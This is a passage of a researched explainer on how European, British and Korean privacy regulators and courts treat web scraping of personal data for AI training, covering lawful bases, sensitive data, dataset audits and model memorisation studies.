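# Scraping personal data from the web to train AI: how privacy regulators treat it

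## How personal data gets from web pages into AI models, and what the law asks

Web scraping is the use of software to visit web pages and to copy and store their content. Companies that build generative AI, which learns patterns from existing examples to produce new text, images or audio, depend on scraping for much of their training material. The pages contain the names, faces, opinions and health details of people who have never dealt with these companies. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what an organisation may do with such information, and the UK has its own version, the UK GDPR. Each country has a data protection authority that enforces these rules, and the EU's authorities agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Since 2023, the authorities have been working out when, if ever, scraping for AI training is lawful.

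### From web page to training set

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, released for public consultation in July 2026, divide scraping into four steps. First, the developer sets the collection criteria, which determine which sites the software should visit, which it should skip, and whether it may add links it finds to its list. In the extraction step, the software copies data from those sites into the developer's storage. The developer then cleans the data by removing duplicates and stray page code and putting dates and numbers into a common format. In the last step, structuring and storing, the developer discards low-quality pages and arranges the rest in a form usable for training.

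Much of what matters for privacy happens in the first step. Targeted scraping collects only pages that meet certain criteria, such as having an address ending in europa.eu, being in one language or covering one topic. In untargeted scraping, the software follows every link it finds, so a short starting list can grow to cover a large part of the internet. The same tools can do either. A developer who scrapes without criteria has little idea whose data it is collecting, but it is still responsible for that data.

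DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, shows how many steps can separate a picture from the page where someone first posted it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was built. Instead of crawling the web themselves, the researchers who made it extracted image addresses and captions from snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, took between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, then filtered and deduplicated them. In April 2023 they released a table of links and captions, with a script that fetches the images, so everyone who uses the dataset scrapes the web again. People have downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets more than two million times.

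### Why public data are still personal data

Personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, either directly from a name or photograph or indirectly by linking it with other information. The GDPR's definition has no exception for information that is already public, so it covers a photograph on an open blog no matter how many people have seen it. Privacy scholars whose work Hong and colleagues review argue for protecting public information because people who post on a forum write for its readers, and because facts scattered across the web are somewhat obscure until a scraper gathers them in one place. State privacy laws in the US, such as California's and Oregon's, do exempt "publicly available" information, but Hong and colleagues think indiscriminate scraping cannot meet the conditions for the exemption.

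The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A developer that buys or downloads a ready-made dataset still has these duties. In principle, whoever scraped the data is accountable for the collection, and the developer is accountable for the training.

### Six lawful bases, of which one is usable

Under Article 6 GDPR, any processing of personal data needs at least one of six lawful bases: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task or legitimate interests. The first five rarely fit a company that scrapes the web.

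Consent is impractical because the company has no contact with the people concerned and usually cannot find them. Putting something online is not consent to its use in training. The contract basis requires a contract with the person whose data the company takes, and there is none. The legal obligation basis does not apply because no law requires a developer to scrape. The vital interests basis is for protecting life, which training a chatbot does not do, and the public task basis is for activities that are set out in law or belong to a body's official role. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, reaches this conclusion in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, and the EDPB takes much the same view.

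That leaves legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if the controller passes a three-part test. For example, a small company might want to scrape an internet forum where hobbyists discuss repairing old valve radios.

**Purpose.** The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot that helps people repair valve radios would qualify. "Advancing AI" would be a poor description of an interest, because nobody could tell from it which data the company needs.

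**Necessity** means that the data must serve the purpose and that no equally effective method would intrude less on people. Repair threads plainly serve the purpose, but members' profile pages and birthdays do not, so the company should leave them out. If the forum's owner offers a licensed copy without user names, the company will have to explain why that copy is not good enough.

**Balancing.** The company weighs its interest against the members' interests and rights. It considers how private the data are, the likely consequences, and what members could reasonably expect to happen to their posts. Members could foresee some reuse if anyone can read the forum and its owner has told them that others may scrape it, but they could hardly have expected it if the posts are behind a login or the owner tells scrapers to stay away. If the members' interests and rights outweigh the company's interest,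 the company can still adopt mitigating measures, which are safeguards beyond those the law already requires, such as letting members opt out before it collects anything. If they still outweigh it, the company may not scrape the members' data on this basis.

Suppose one member mentions in a thread on soldering that Parkinson's disease has made his hands too unsteady for the work. This is special category data, which includes data about health, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and the company needs one of these exceptions as well as its lawful basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, but explicit consent is. Another exception applies where the person has "manifestly" made the information public, which might cover the man's own post but would not cover a friend's post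 about him. In the ICO's view, Article 9 applies whether or not a controller intends to process such data, so it doesn't help that the company wanted only soldering tips. A scraper often cannot tell what a page contains until it has copied it, and the EDPB's 2026 draft proposes a solution to this problem.

### The harms that regulators name

Both the British and the European documents discuss people's loss of control over their data. People publish something for one purpose, and a company they have never heard of uses it for another. The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where an organisation gets personal data from a source other than the person and processes it without that person's knowledge. It treats this processing as high-risk. People who do not know that a developer holds their data will not ask for a copy, correct a mistake or object. The EDPB adds that even people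 who do know will find it hard to stop scrapers from collecting their data.

The EDPB also expects mass collection to make people feel watched and lead some to censor themselves. One reason is that a model, especially one with web search, might help identify a person who meant to write anonymously, or help build a profile of them. This fear is plausible, but the EDPB gives no figures for it. Deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people) threaten the dignity of the people they depict and can also cost them money. The ICO gives the example of a fashion model who loses work because a show uses a digital copy of her instead.

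Other harms come from the way models store what they learn. A language model holds statistical associations between words, not a file on each person, as Staufer explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). When the context provides little information, the model may invent false details about a real person. The EDPB therefore considers that the GDPR's accuracy principle covers the training data and, where a developer expects its model to produce personal data, the output as well.

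The lack of a file also makes deletion difficult. A website can take down a page, but with current techniques a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a finished model. The developer can retrain the model without the data, but the ICO describes the money and time required as extreme. The problem is most serious when a model has memorised specific training data and may reproduce it in its output. In 2024 the EDPB took up the separate legal question of whether such a model is itself personal data.

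### What researchers have found in a dataset

The CommonPool audit is good evidence of what untargeted scraping brings in. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. Software flagged possible personal details in the captions and in text visible in the images. Because the software raised many false alarms, the researchers checked flagged items by eye before counting them.

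They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. They also found 142 entries that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, nearly all with a face in the picture. Some came from news articles, where the person had probably agreed only to an interview. One image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

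A search of the dataset for résumés and cover letters produced 3,634 images that the team could download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team matched 168 of those to a person online, usually on LinkedIn, counting a match only if at least three details agreed. Scaled up to the whole dataset, these results give an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents. Some listed disabilities or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

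The team also ran a second face detector over 100,000 images to check CommonPool's download script, which blurs faces by default. The script had missed every face in 854 images of real people, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full dataset. Most of these faces were tiny, so it would often be hard to recognise someone from the face alone, though a caption may include their name.

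Both figures are low estimates because the text searches focused on English and the tools miss some cases. They cover only the dataset, not the models developers have trained on it. Companies seldom disclose their training data, and Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool. But they note that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an older dataset used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

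### What researchers have found in models

How much of this personal data survives training is disputed. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models on famous and invented people, then showed 303 EU residents what one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, associated with their names. Participants chose which personal features to check from a list of 50 and judged the answers themselves. GPT-4o's top guess was right 45 per cent of the time overall, and at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 features.

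The second number is less alarming than it sounds. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, on which the model did well for seven of the eight who asked. Others, such as sex and native language, are often easy to infer from a name. GPT-4o did badly on details that are hard to guess, getting 2 of 44 dates of birth, none of 4 phone numbers and none of 9 medical conditions right. For famous people, both GPT-4o and GPT-5 usually gave the correct date of birth. The results on sexual orientation are harder to dismiss, with 51 of 61 answers correct. Guessing the most common answer could explain many of those, but a company whose product states a named person's sexual orientation is handling special category data, however the model arrived at the answer.

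Accuracy was about 61 per cent for features that participants had seen or put online and 32 per cent for the rest, which suggests that the model had retained something from the web. It was also much higher for people whose names indicated their national or cultural background, which suggests that the model was inferring features from names. Staufer and Morehouse say that their method cannot distinguish retention from inference. Participants regarded only 4 per cent of the outputs as privacy violations, but 72 per cent of participants wanted to be able to have such data erased or corrected.

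Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier research has exaggerated the danger. They tested three open models in 32 languages. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could check whether it contained a particular email address or phone number. In their main test, the largest model reproduced about 1 per cent of the email addresses and 0.2 per cent of the phone numbers. In most of those cases the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number one or two digits different from the phone number. Without such hints, the rate fell to almost zero in every language.

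This is a useful correction, but the largest of the three models has only 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and all three are several years old. Earlier studies that Luo and colleagues cite found that larger models memorise more, so the result may not hold for the much larger systems now in use. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) supports Luo and colleagues on one point, finding that most strings that earlier work had flagged as memorised contained no sensitive personal details. However, *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial leakage of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses from Meta's Llama 3.2.

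None of this research measures how often a model's output causes people harm, such as losing a job or being stalked. Staufer and Morehouse queried GPT-4o through a developer interface with fewer safety filters than the consumer chatbot, and they caution that their results cannot predict how often such details surface in everyday use. A developer needs a lawful basis whether or not anyone is harmed, but this lack of evidence affects the balancing test, in which the EDPB wants controllers to consider how likely the further consequences are.

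## 2023 and 2024: the first joint statement and three national answers

On 24 August 2023, twelve data protection authorities published the first international statement on scraping, the *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy*. It did not mention AI training. The signatories were the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and authorities from Argentina, Australia, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. All belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators.

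No EU country's authority signed the joint statement. Neither did the US Federal Trade Commission or the California Privacy Protection Agency, although both belong to the Assembly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Global Regulators Highlight Potential Harms of Data Scraping and Best Practices* (2023), thought the US agencies probably didn't sign because of the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee that has led US states to leave most public information out of their privacy laws.

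### Why the regulators wrote to the scraped sites

The signatories said scrapers must obey privacy law, but addressed most of their advice to the sites that scrapers copy. They argued that sites have a legal duty to protect the personal data they host, even data that anyone can read. In many countries, a mass scraping incident can count as a data breach that the site must report. The signatories sent the statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and invited them to show within a month how they complied.

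The regulators recommended that platforms combine several controls, with stricter ones for more sensitive data. A platform could limit how many profiles one account may visit in an hour, watch for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast, and block suspicious IP addresses. If it caught a scraper, it could demand that the scraper delete the data and confirm the deletion.

The signatories did not say why they addressed the six companies, but the misuses they listed suggest that the companies were easier to reach than the people misusing the data. They were worried about phishing, fraudulent loan applications, spam, facial recognition databases and foreign intelligence services, and the people behind these are hard to find and unlikely to answer a regulator's letter. The signatories also pointed out that a user who deletes an account cannot retrieve what a scraper has already taken,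 which is a good reason to stop the copying.

This approach is less suited to AI developers. Most are known companies with offices and lawyers, and several of the six companies that received the statement were training models themselves.

The regulators took this up in October 2024, after discussions with some of the platforms, an industry alliance against scraping and a commercial scraping company. Regulators from Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain had joined them by then. In the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its fellow signatories told companies that privacy law applies when they train AI on scraped data or on data from their own platforms. They wrote that this law determines whether and to what extent companies may use personal data to develop AI. They did not name a lawful basis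 or describe what would satisfy one.

Several platforms had said they allow some scraping under their terms and conditions, which require the scraper to obey the law. The signatories replied that contract terms cannot make scraping lawful by themselves. They said the platform needs its own lawful basis for granting access, must be open about what it allows, and should check that the scraper keeps to the limits. Publishers and artists propose licensed data as the main alternative to scraping for AI training, but a licence alone does not ensure compliance with privacy law.

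By the time this second statement appeared, the British, Dutch and Korean authorities had each addressed AI training in more detail. Of the three, only the British authority, the ICO, had signed the joint statements.

### United Kingdom: developers must prove that they need to scrape

In January 2024, the ICO published its *Generative AI first call for evidence*, asking for comments on its provisional view that legitimate interests could cover scraping for AI training. The document took developers through the three-part test.

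The ICO accepted a developer's interest in making money from a model as a valid purpose, as long as the developer described that interest specifically. A developer could also rely on benefits to society, but would have to show that the model was delivering them.

The ICO nearly decided the question of necessity in developers' favour. It understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides. It saw little evidence that smaller, proprietary databases would be enough, though it invited people to show otherwise.

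The remaining step, balancing, depended largely on how the developer released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own platform can control what people do with it. One that lets other companies' software query the model through an API can still filter outputs and limit queries. But a developer that gives out copies of the model may have no way of knowing how others use them. Contractual restrictions might help if the developer could show that users followed them.

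The ICO received 77 responses from organisations and 16 from members of the public. Creative industries supplied 18 of them and the technology sector eight. Of the 31 people and organisations that answered through the survey, 19 (61 per cent) agreed with the ICO's analysis. This is weak evidence of general support, because most respondents did not use the survey and the ICO gives no comparable figure for the rest. (Its count of 31 survey responses and 47 emails also falls 15 short of the total.)

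In its *Call for evidence response*, the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, accepted that developers could in principle pass the test if they adopted technical and organisational safeguards.

Developers told the ICO that they could not train generative models without scraped data. They said they needed the quantity, and that variety makes models more accurate and less biased. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours data-driven innovation, agreed in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Lawful Basis for Web Scraping* (2024) that there was no practical alternative. It argued that synthetic data, which an AI model generates, would not remove the need for scraping, since that model must first learn from real data. Many respondents from the creative industries disagreed and pointed to datasets that developers could license from publishers.

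The two sides also disagreed about what people should expect. The Center argued that anyone who deliberately puts information online should expect others to process it, as search engines already do. It added that site owners can refuse through robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and that nearly 20 per cent of the 1,000 largest websites were blocking AI crawlers. The figure shows that site owners can object, but the people whose data appear on the sites usually have no say in what the file contains.

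Civil society groups argued the opposite. They said that people cannot judge the effects of processing they do not know about and lose control of their data, so in most cases their rights should override the developer's interests. The groups also doubted that a developer could ever meet the extra conditions for special category data. This second objection is harder to answer, because even a large social benefit in the balancing test does not provide the exception that Article 9 requires.

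The ICO published its conclusions in December 2024 and described its position as largely unchanged, but it did change its view on whether scraping is necessary. Respondents had shown that other ways of collecting data exist, such as publishers gathering personal data directly from people and licensing them openly. The ICO therefore expects a developer to explain why it cannot use such a source. It called the question of whether licensed data could replace scraping unsettled. A developer that needs far more text than publishers can license can still reasonably argue that scraping is necessary. But the ICO did not say how much worse a model would have to be without scraped data for scraping to count as necessary.

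The other change concerned transparency. The ICO knew that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to inform people whose data they obtain from other sources. It warned that a developer is likely to struggle with the balancing test if it tells people too little for them to exercise their rights. Respondents had suggested many technical safeguards, but the ICO had too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they worked. As a first step, it wanted developers to give people and publishers accessible, specific information about the personal data the developers had collected.

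In the full consultation response, the ICO (2024) also rejected the comparison with search engines. A search engine points people to information and lets them ask for results about themselves to be removed, whereas a generative model combines information into something new, and developers' current practices make removal difficult. The ICO added that people don't necessarily expect a practice just because it is common in the industry, particularly when they posted the information years earlier for another purpose.

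Many respondents from the creative industries argued that scraping breaches copyright law and therefore cannot be lawful under data protection law. The ICO agreed that processing which breaches copyright law would also breach data protection law, but said it had no remit to decide whether developers had infringed copyright.

### Netherlands: a commercial interest is not enough

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reached a much stricter conclusion. On 1 May 2024 it warned that scraping personal data for purposes such as AI training is "almost always a violation" of the GDPR, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch web-scraping guidance warns businesses of GDPR breach risks*. The AP's detailed guidelines for private organisations and individuals, *Richtlijnen scraping door private organisaties en particulieren* (2024), are slightly milder, though the difference matters little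 to a developer that wants a large part of the web. In them, the AP wrote that scraping will not be allowed "in many cases", and that it seems only targeted or very targeted scraping can be lawful.

The AP recognised an interest as legitimate only if the law protects it, whether in a written rule or an unwritten principle. Fraud prevention, computer security and freedom of information can qualify, but a wish to make money does not. The AP applied this expressly to companies that scrape personal data to train generative AI. A company with only a commercial interest therefore fails the purpose test, whatever it does about necessity or safeguards.

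A Dutch court had already asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this reading was correct, and the AP kept to it while waiting for an answer. The Court of Justice ruled against the AP's premise in October 2024. Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulator Adopts Restrictive GDPR Position on Data Scraping Impacting AI Technologies* (2024) reported criticism from Dutch lawmakers and the European Commission. In *Scraping is almost always illegal*, the Dutch law firm FLIB called the AP's view particularly strict and questioned how it would fare at European level.

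The guidance did not depend entirely on that premise, because a company might have a second, legally protected interest, and the AP would then consider necessity and balancing. It thought the intrusion grew with the breadth of the search and with repeated scraping, and became considerably worse if someone could search the resulting database by name. It also considered people's expectations, since much of what is online about a person comes from someone else, such as an employer or sports club, and many people posted their own material before scraping in its present form was widely known.

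The AP suggested that a company could improve its position by honouring every request for deletion, following robots.txt, and removing or disguising personal data as soon as possible. It warned that these steps would certainly not always be enough.

The AP also applied the stricter rules for special category data to the whole of any database that mixed it with ordinary personal data. A developer that could not rule out having collected someone's medical details would therefore need an Article 9 exception for the entire collection.

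The AP took a narrow view of the exception for information that people have manifestly made public. Under this reading, people do so when they write about their health on their own public blog or change a private social media profile to a public one, but not when they merely leave a public default setting in place. No developer could check these circumstances across billions of pages.

The Court of Justice had excused search engines from checking in advance whether an exception applied to the pages they index. The AP thought the court might one day also excuse scrapers at the collection stage, if they could reliably recognise special category data and delete them before doing anything else. It considered this uncertain and wrote the rest of its guidance assuming that the full ban applies.

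The AP left little room for lawful scraping. The GDPR does not cover a hobbyist who scrapes for private use and shares the results with a few friends, provided there is no commercial aim and the data do not end up in a public repository. Among organisations, the AP considered compliance more likely for a company that scrapes news sites for items relevant to its own work, a web shop that collects reviews from its own pages, and an organisation that monitors public security forums for threats to its systems. Even these would need a case-by-case assessment. The AP thought that scraping the internet to build and sell profiles of people, scraping closed accounts or forums, and using social media posts to decide whether someone gets insurance could probably never comply.

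Developers based outside the EU have somewhat more room. The AP considered that they could scrape the web to train a model that generates images or code without falling under the GDPR, as long as they offered no goods or services in the EU and did not monitor people's behaviour there.

### South Korea: a lawful basis with conditions

On 17 July 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) published a guide to using publicly available personal data for AI. Yoo's *South Korea unveils guidelines on AI developers' use of publicly available personal data* (2024) reported that the PIPC wanted to reduce privacy infringements and resolve the legal uncertainty that companies faced. The second aim addressed a complaint from industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025) found that developers'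 greatest difficulty was the lack of a clear lawful basis other than consent.

Under the guide, a developer may use publicly available personal data for AI training on the basis of Article 15(1)(vi) of the Personal Information Protection Act, Korea's counterpart to legitimate interests. According to KLRI's summary, the developer's interest must clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned, and the developer must keep the data safe and provide ways for people to exercise their rights.

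The word "clearly" makes the Korean test stricter on paper than the European one. Under the GDPR, a developer fails the balancing test only if people's interests and rights outweigh its own, so it could pass a close case that it would fail in Korea. The practical difference depends on how strictly the PIPC applies the word, and the guide was meant to help companies use such data.

The guide recommends both technical and administrative safeguards, as reported by Kim, in *Government Sets New Standards for Handling Public Data in AI Development*. The PIPC set out safeguards in more detail in its guidelines on generative AI of August 2025, which KLRI also summarises. They cover three levels:

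- **Data.** The developer should verify where its training data came from. It should delete, pseudonymise or anonymise unique identifiers and sensitive information, and use technologies designed to protect privacy.
- **Model.** It should use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, to reduce risks, and should limit how much personal data the model memorises and discloses.
- **System.** It should control access to the model, filter what goes in and comes out, and add functions that detect and block personal data in prompts and answers.

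Duties continue after development. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a company should test the system and fix any privacy risks before releasing it, and should publish and enforce an acceptable use policy. After release, it must give people a way to report harmful outputs and respond to requests to exercise their rights, including the right to object to automated decisions.

The 2025 guidelines, which Baker McKenzie's *South Korea Sets AI Standard* called groundbreaking, do not have the force of a statute. Like the 2024 guide, they only set out how the PIPC interprets the Act, though that is valuable to companies.

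In August 2026 Korea's National Assembly passed an amendment that adds a separate basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026). The bills that KLRI had examined the year before would have let an organisation reuse data it had already lawfully collected for another purpose, in their original form and without fresh consent, if the PIPC approved. The 2024 guide addresses a different situation, in which a developer collects strangers' data from the web.

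### One developer, three authorities

Suppose that in late July 2024 a company planned to scrape public blogs to train a chatbot, which it would sell in all three countries. Its only aim was profit. One of the blogs belonged to a woman who wrote mostly about her garden, but also about her depression and her brother's diabetes.

The ICO would provisionally have said yes, with conditions. Its call for evidence lists blogs among the sources that developers scrape. The ICO would have accepted profit as a reason for scraping if the company described its product specifically, and it would probably have accepted that scraping was necessary. The company would then have had to show that it could limit the risks to bloggers and let them exercise their rights, which is easier if it runs a chatbot on its own platform than if it releases a model that anyone can download. The ICO had not yet considered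 special category data in this consultation, so the posts about illness would have remained a problem.

In the Netherlands the plan would have failed at once, since profit was the company's only interest. If the company had also had a legally protected interest, the plan would still have had to pass the necessity and balancing tests, where the breadth of the collection would have counted against it. The woman had made her own depression public by writing about it on her blog, but she could not make her brother's diabetes public on his behalf. With his diagnosis in the database, the company would have needed an Article 9 exception even for the posts about roses.

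The PIPC would have been the most receptive. Under its guide, the company could have had a lawful basis if its interest clearly outweighed the bloggers' rights, and if it protected the data and gave bloggers a way to exercise those rights. The company would still have had to show that it met these conditions for the woman and her brother, but seeking a profit would not have disqualified it from the start.

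## October 2024 to 2025: the EU court, the EDPB opinion and the first cases

In May 2024 the Dutch authority told AI developers that profit alone cannot justify scraping. On 4 October the EU's highest court rejected the reasoning behind that advice in a case about a tennis association. In December the EDPB published an opinion on AI models that applied to every EU country, and Italy announced a fine against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

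### The tennis association that sold its members' details

The CJEU's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024) concerns the Dutch national tennis association. Anyone who joins an affiliated club also automatically becomes a member of the association. In June 2018, the association sold its members' names and addresses to two sponsors. One was a sports shop that wanted to post members a leaflet of special offers. The other, the largest gambling company in the Netherlands, also received birth dates, phone numbers and email addresses for a telephone sales campaign. Some members complained, and in December 2019 the AP fined the association €525,000.

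The association had not asked for consent, so it relied on legitimate interests. It said it wanted closer ties with its members and cheaper tennis for them. The AP replied that an interest counts only if the law sets it out. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed, because the GDPR contains no such requirement and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) gives direct marketing as an example of a legitimate interest. A commercial interest can therefore qualify as long as it is lawful.

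The association still had to pass the other two tests, which the CJEU left to the court in Amsterdam. Its guidance was unfavourable to the association. The processing had to be "strictly necessary", and the association could have asked its members beforehand whether they wanted their details passed on. That might have served its interest just as well and left members in control. For the balancing test, the Amsterdam court would have to consider whether people joining a tennis club could expect their details to reach a gambling company, and whether the sales calls might expose some of them to addiction.

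A developer that scrapes the web cannot ask millions of strangers in advance, so it has a better excuse for not asking than the association had. But it may have other options, such as collecting less data or buying a licence. The lack of contact also counts against the developer in the balancing test, because the GDPR ties people's reasonable expectations to their relationship with the controller, and these people have no relationship with the developer.

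The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *CJEU Commercial interest may be considered necessary for controller's legitimate interest* that the judgment contradicted the AP's guidance from earlier that year. The company that wanted to scrape the gardener's blog for profit would therefore no longer fail the purpose test in the Netherlands, but the AP's objections to broad collection and to databases containing special category data would still apply.

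### Why Ireland asked for an opinion

On 4 September 2024, a month before the judgment, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sent the EDPB four questions about AI models. The DPC explains in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that it is the lead authority for the whole EU for many of the world's largest technology companies, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It told the EDPB that national authorities had no common position on how the GDPR applied to AI models.

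On 17 December, the EDPB adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in response to questions from Ireland. Ireland had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, how a company can justify training and later using a model on the basis of legitimate interests, and what happens if the training was unlawful. The opinion is addressed to the authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it in their investigations, and it does not judge any particular company or model.

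### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A company that runs an anonymous model therefore needs no lawful basis for the model itself, and people have no right to make the company remove their data from it.

The EDPB said that trained models are not always anonymous. A model tuned to imitate one person's voice, for example, is plainly not anonymous. Even if the developer did not intend the model to imitate anyone, personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and someone may be able to extract them.

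A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to show that anyone would be very unlikely to extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or to obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB says both likelihoods should be "insignificant" for every person concerned, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends partly on cost, time and available technology.

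A low average rate of leakage does not satisfy this standard. The largest model that Luo and colleagues tested reproduced about 1 per cent of email addresses. The developer of such a model could not meet the standard by pointing to the other 99 per cent if a reasonably likely prompt would extract the 1 per cent.

How the developer releases the model also matters. A model that only the developer's employees can use faces fewer likely attacks than one that anyone can download. Output filters can stop a chatbot from displaying personal data, but they may offer no protection against someone who has the model's parameters.

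The EDPB suggested that authorities could examine which sources the developer avoided, what it filtered out before training, and whether it used differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the model. Developers should also test their models against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. But passing these tests proves resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documentation does not support the claim that the model is anonymous, an authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

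The EDPB gave no number for "insignificant", so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same model. A claim of anonymity that is sound today may also fail if someone invents a better attack.

### Applying the three-part test to training

The EDPB followed the tennis judgment on the purpose test. It accepted that developing a chatbot to assist users, or a system to detect fraud, may be a legitimate interest.

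The necessity test depends largely on how much personal data the developer wants to use. The developer may not use personal data if a model that involves none could achieve the same purpose. Otherwise, the authority should ask whether the amount is proportionate. Safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass this test, even if the model is not anonymous.

On the balancing test, the EDPB warned that scraping can affect people significantly because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people. Whether a page was public is only one factor in deciding if people could expect the processing. Authorities should also consider the site's privacy settings, any link between the person and the developer, and whether the person knows that the data are online. Describing the processing in the developer's privacy policy does not automatically mean that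 people could expect it. That seems right for scraping, since few of the people affected will have visited the developer's website.

The EDPB also proposed mitigating measures for training in general. Developers could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, which suits language models because the substance of the data often doesn't matter to the training. They could also wait between collecting data and using it, to give people time to object, and accept every objection without asking for reasons.

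Other measures apply specifically to scraping:

- leaving out publications that could expose people to abuse or violence, and sites on particularly sensitive subjects
- staying away from sites that object through robots.txt or a similar signal
- limiting collection by date or other criteria
- keeping an opt-out list on which people can identify themselves on particular sites, if possible before collection starts.

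The opt-out list is the weakest of these measures. People have to know that the developer exists and give it identifying information to stop it from collecting such information. The EDPB called its list of measures non-exhaustive and non-prescriptive, so a developer cannot tell from it how many would be enough.

For models already in use, the EDPB suggested output filters and easier ways for people to have personal data removed from what a model produces. It also encouraged companies to publish their balancing tests.

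### What happens to a model built on unlawful data

The EDPB answered Ireland's last question with three scenarios, which an invented company, Strider, can help illustrate. Strider scrapes the websites of amateur running clubs to train a chatbot that helps people prepare for races. It copies runners' names, home towns and phone numbers without weighing their interests, and an authority finds that it had no lawful basis. When someone asks the model about a club in Ghent, the answer sometimes includes the secretary's private number.

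**Strider runs the chatbot itself.** The authority can fine Strider or order it to delete some or all of the dataset. It can even order Strider to erase the model if that is proportionate, though it may first consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the authority orders Strider to delete the secretary's data, Strider must stop processing them in the chatbot.

Without such an order, running the chatbot is not automatically unlawful. The authority has to examine whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the lack of a lawful basis for training affects the lawfulness of use. If Strider relies on legitimate interests to run the chatbot, the unlawful scraping counts against it in the balancing test. The secretary, for example, could hardly have expected a chatbot to give out a number that Strider had collected unlawfully.

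**A shoe shop buys the model and runs it on its own website.** Strider remains responsible for the training, but the shop is also a controller and has to justify its own use. Before installing the model, the shop should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. It cannot claim that it didn't know about the decision against Strider if that decision was public. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses.

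Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB said that authorities may take this declaration into account but that it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A built-in filter that blocks phone numbers and that the shop cannot switch off would help the shop in its own balancing test.

**Strider makes the model anonymous first.** Strider changes the model so that nobody can realistically obtain a runner's details from it, and can prove this. The GDPR then no longer applies to operating the model, whether Strider or the shop does so, and the unlawful scraping does not make operating it unlawful. If runners type their own details into the chatbot, the GDPR applies to those details, but the authority judges that processing separately.

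This last outcome is generous to developers, since Strider keeps a product that it built by breaking the law. The benefit is limited because anonymity is hard to prove and the authority can still act on the original breach, with the same range of measures as before. The EDPB did not say when it would be proportionate to order the erasure of a model that had since become anonymous.

### The subject the opinion left out

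The EDPB did not examine special category data, which was the most important omission for scraping. It also did not examine automated decisions, the reuse of data for new purposes, impact assessments or data protection by design.

On sensitive data, the EDPB's opinion only quoted earlier rulings, including a 2023 CJEU judgment against Meta. That judgment supports the AP's view that Article 9 covers the whole of a mixed database, at least where a company cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data when it collects them. Read literally, the judgment would rule out most untargeted scraping, even by a developer that passes all three parts of the legitimate interest test. The EDPB did not propose a solution until its draft guidelines of 2026.

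### Italy fines OpenAI, and a court annuls the fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had intervened long before this guidance existed. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It was concerned about the bug and the apparent lack of a lawful basis for training.

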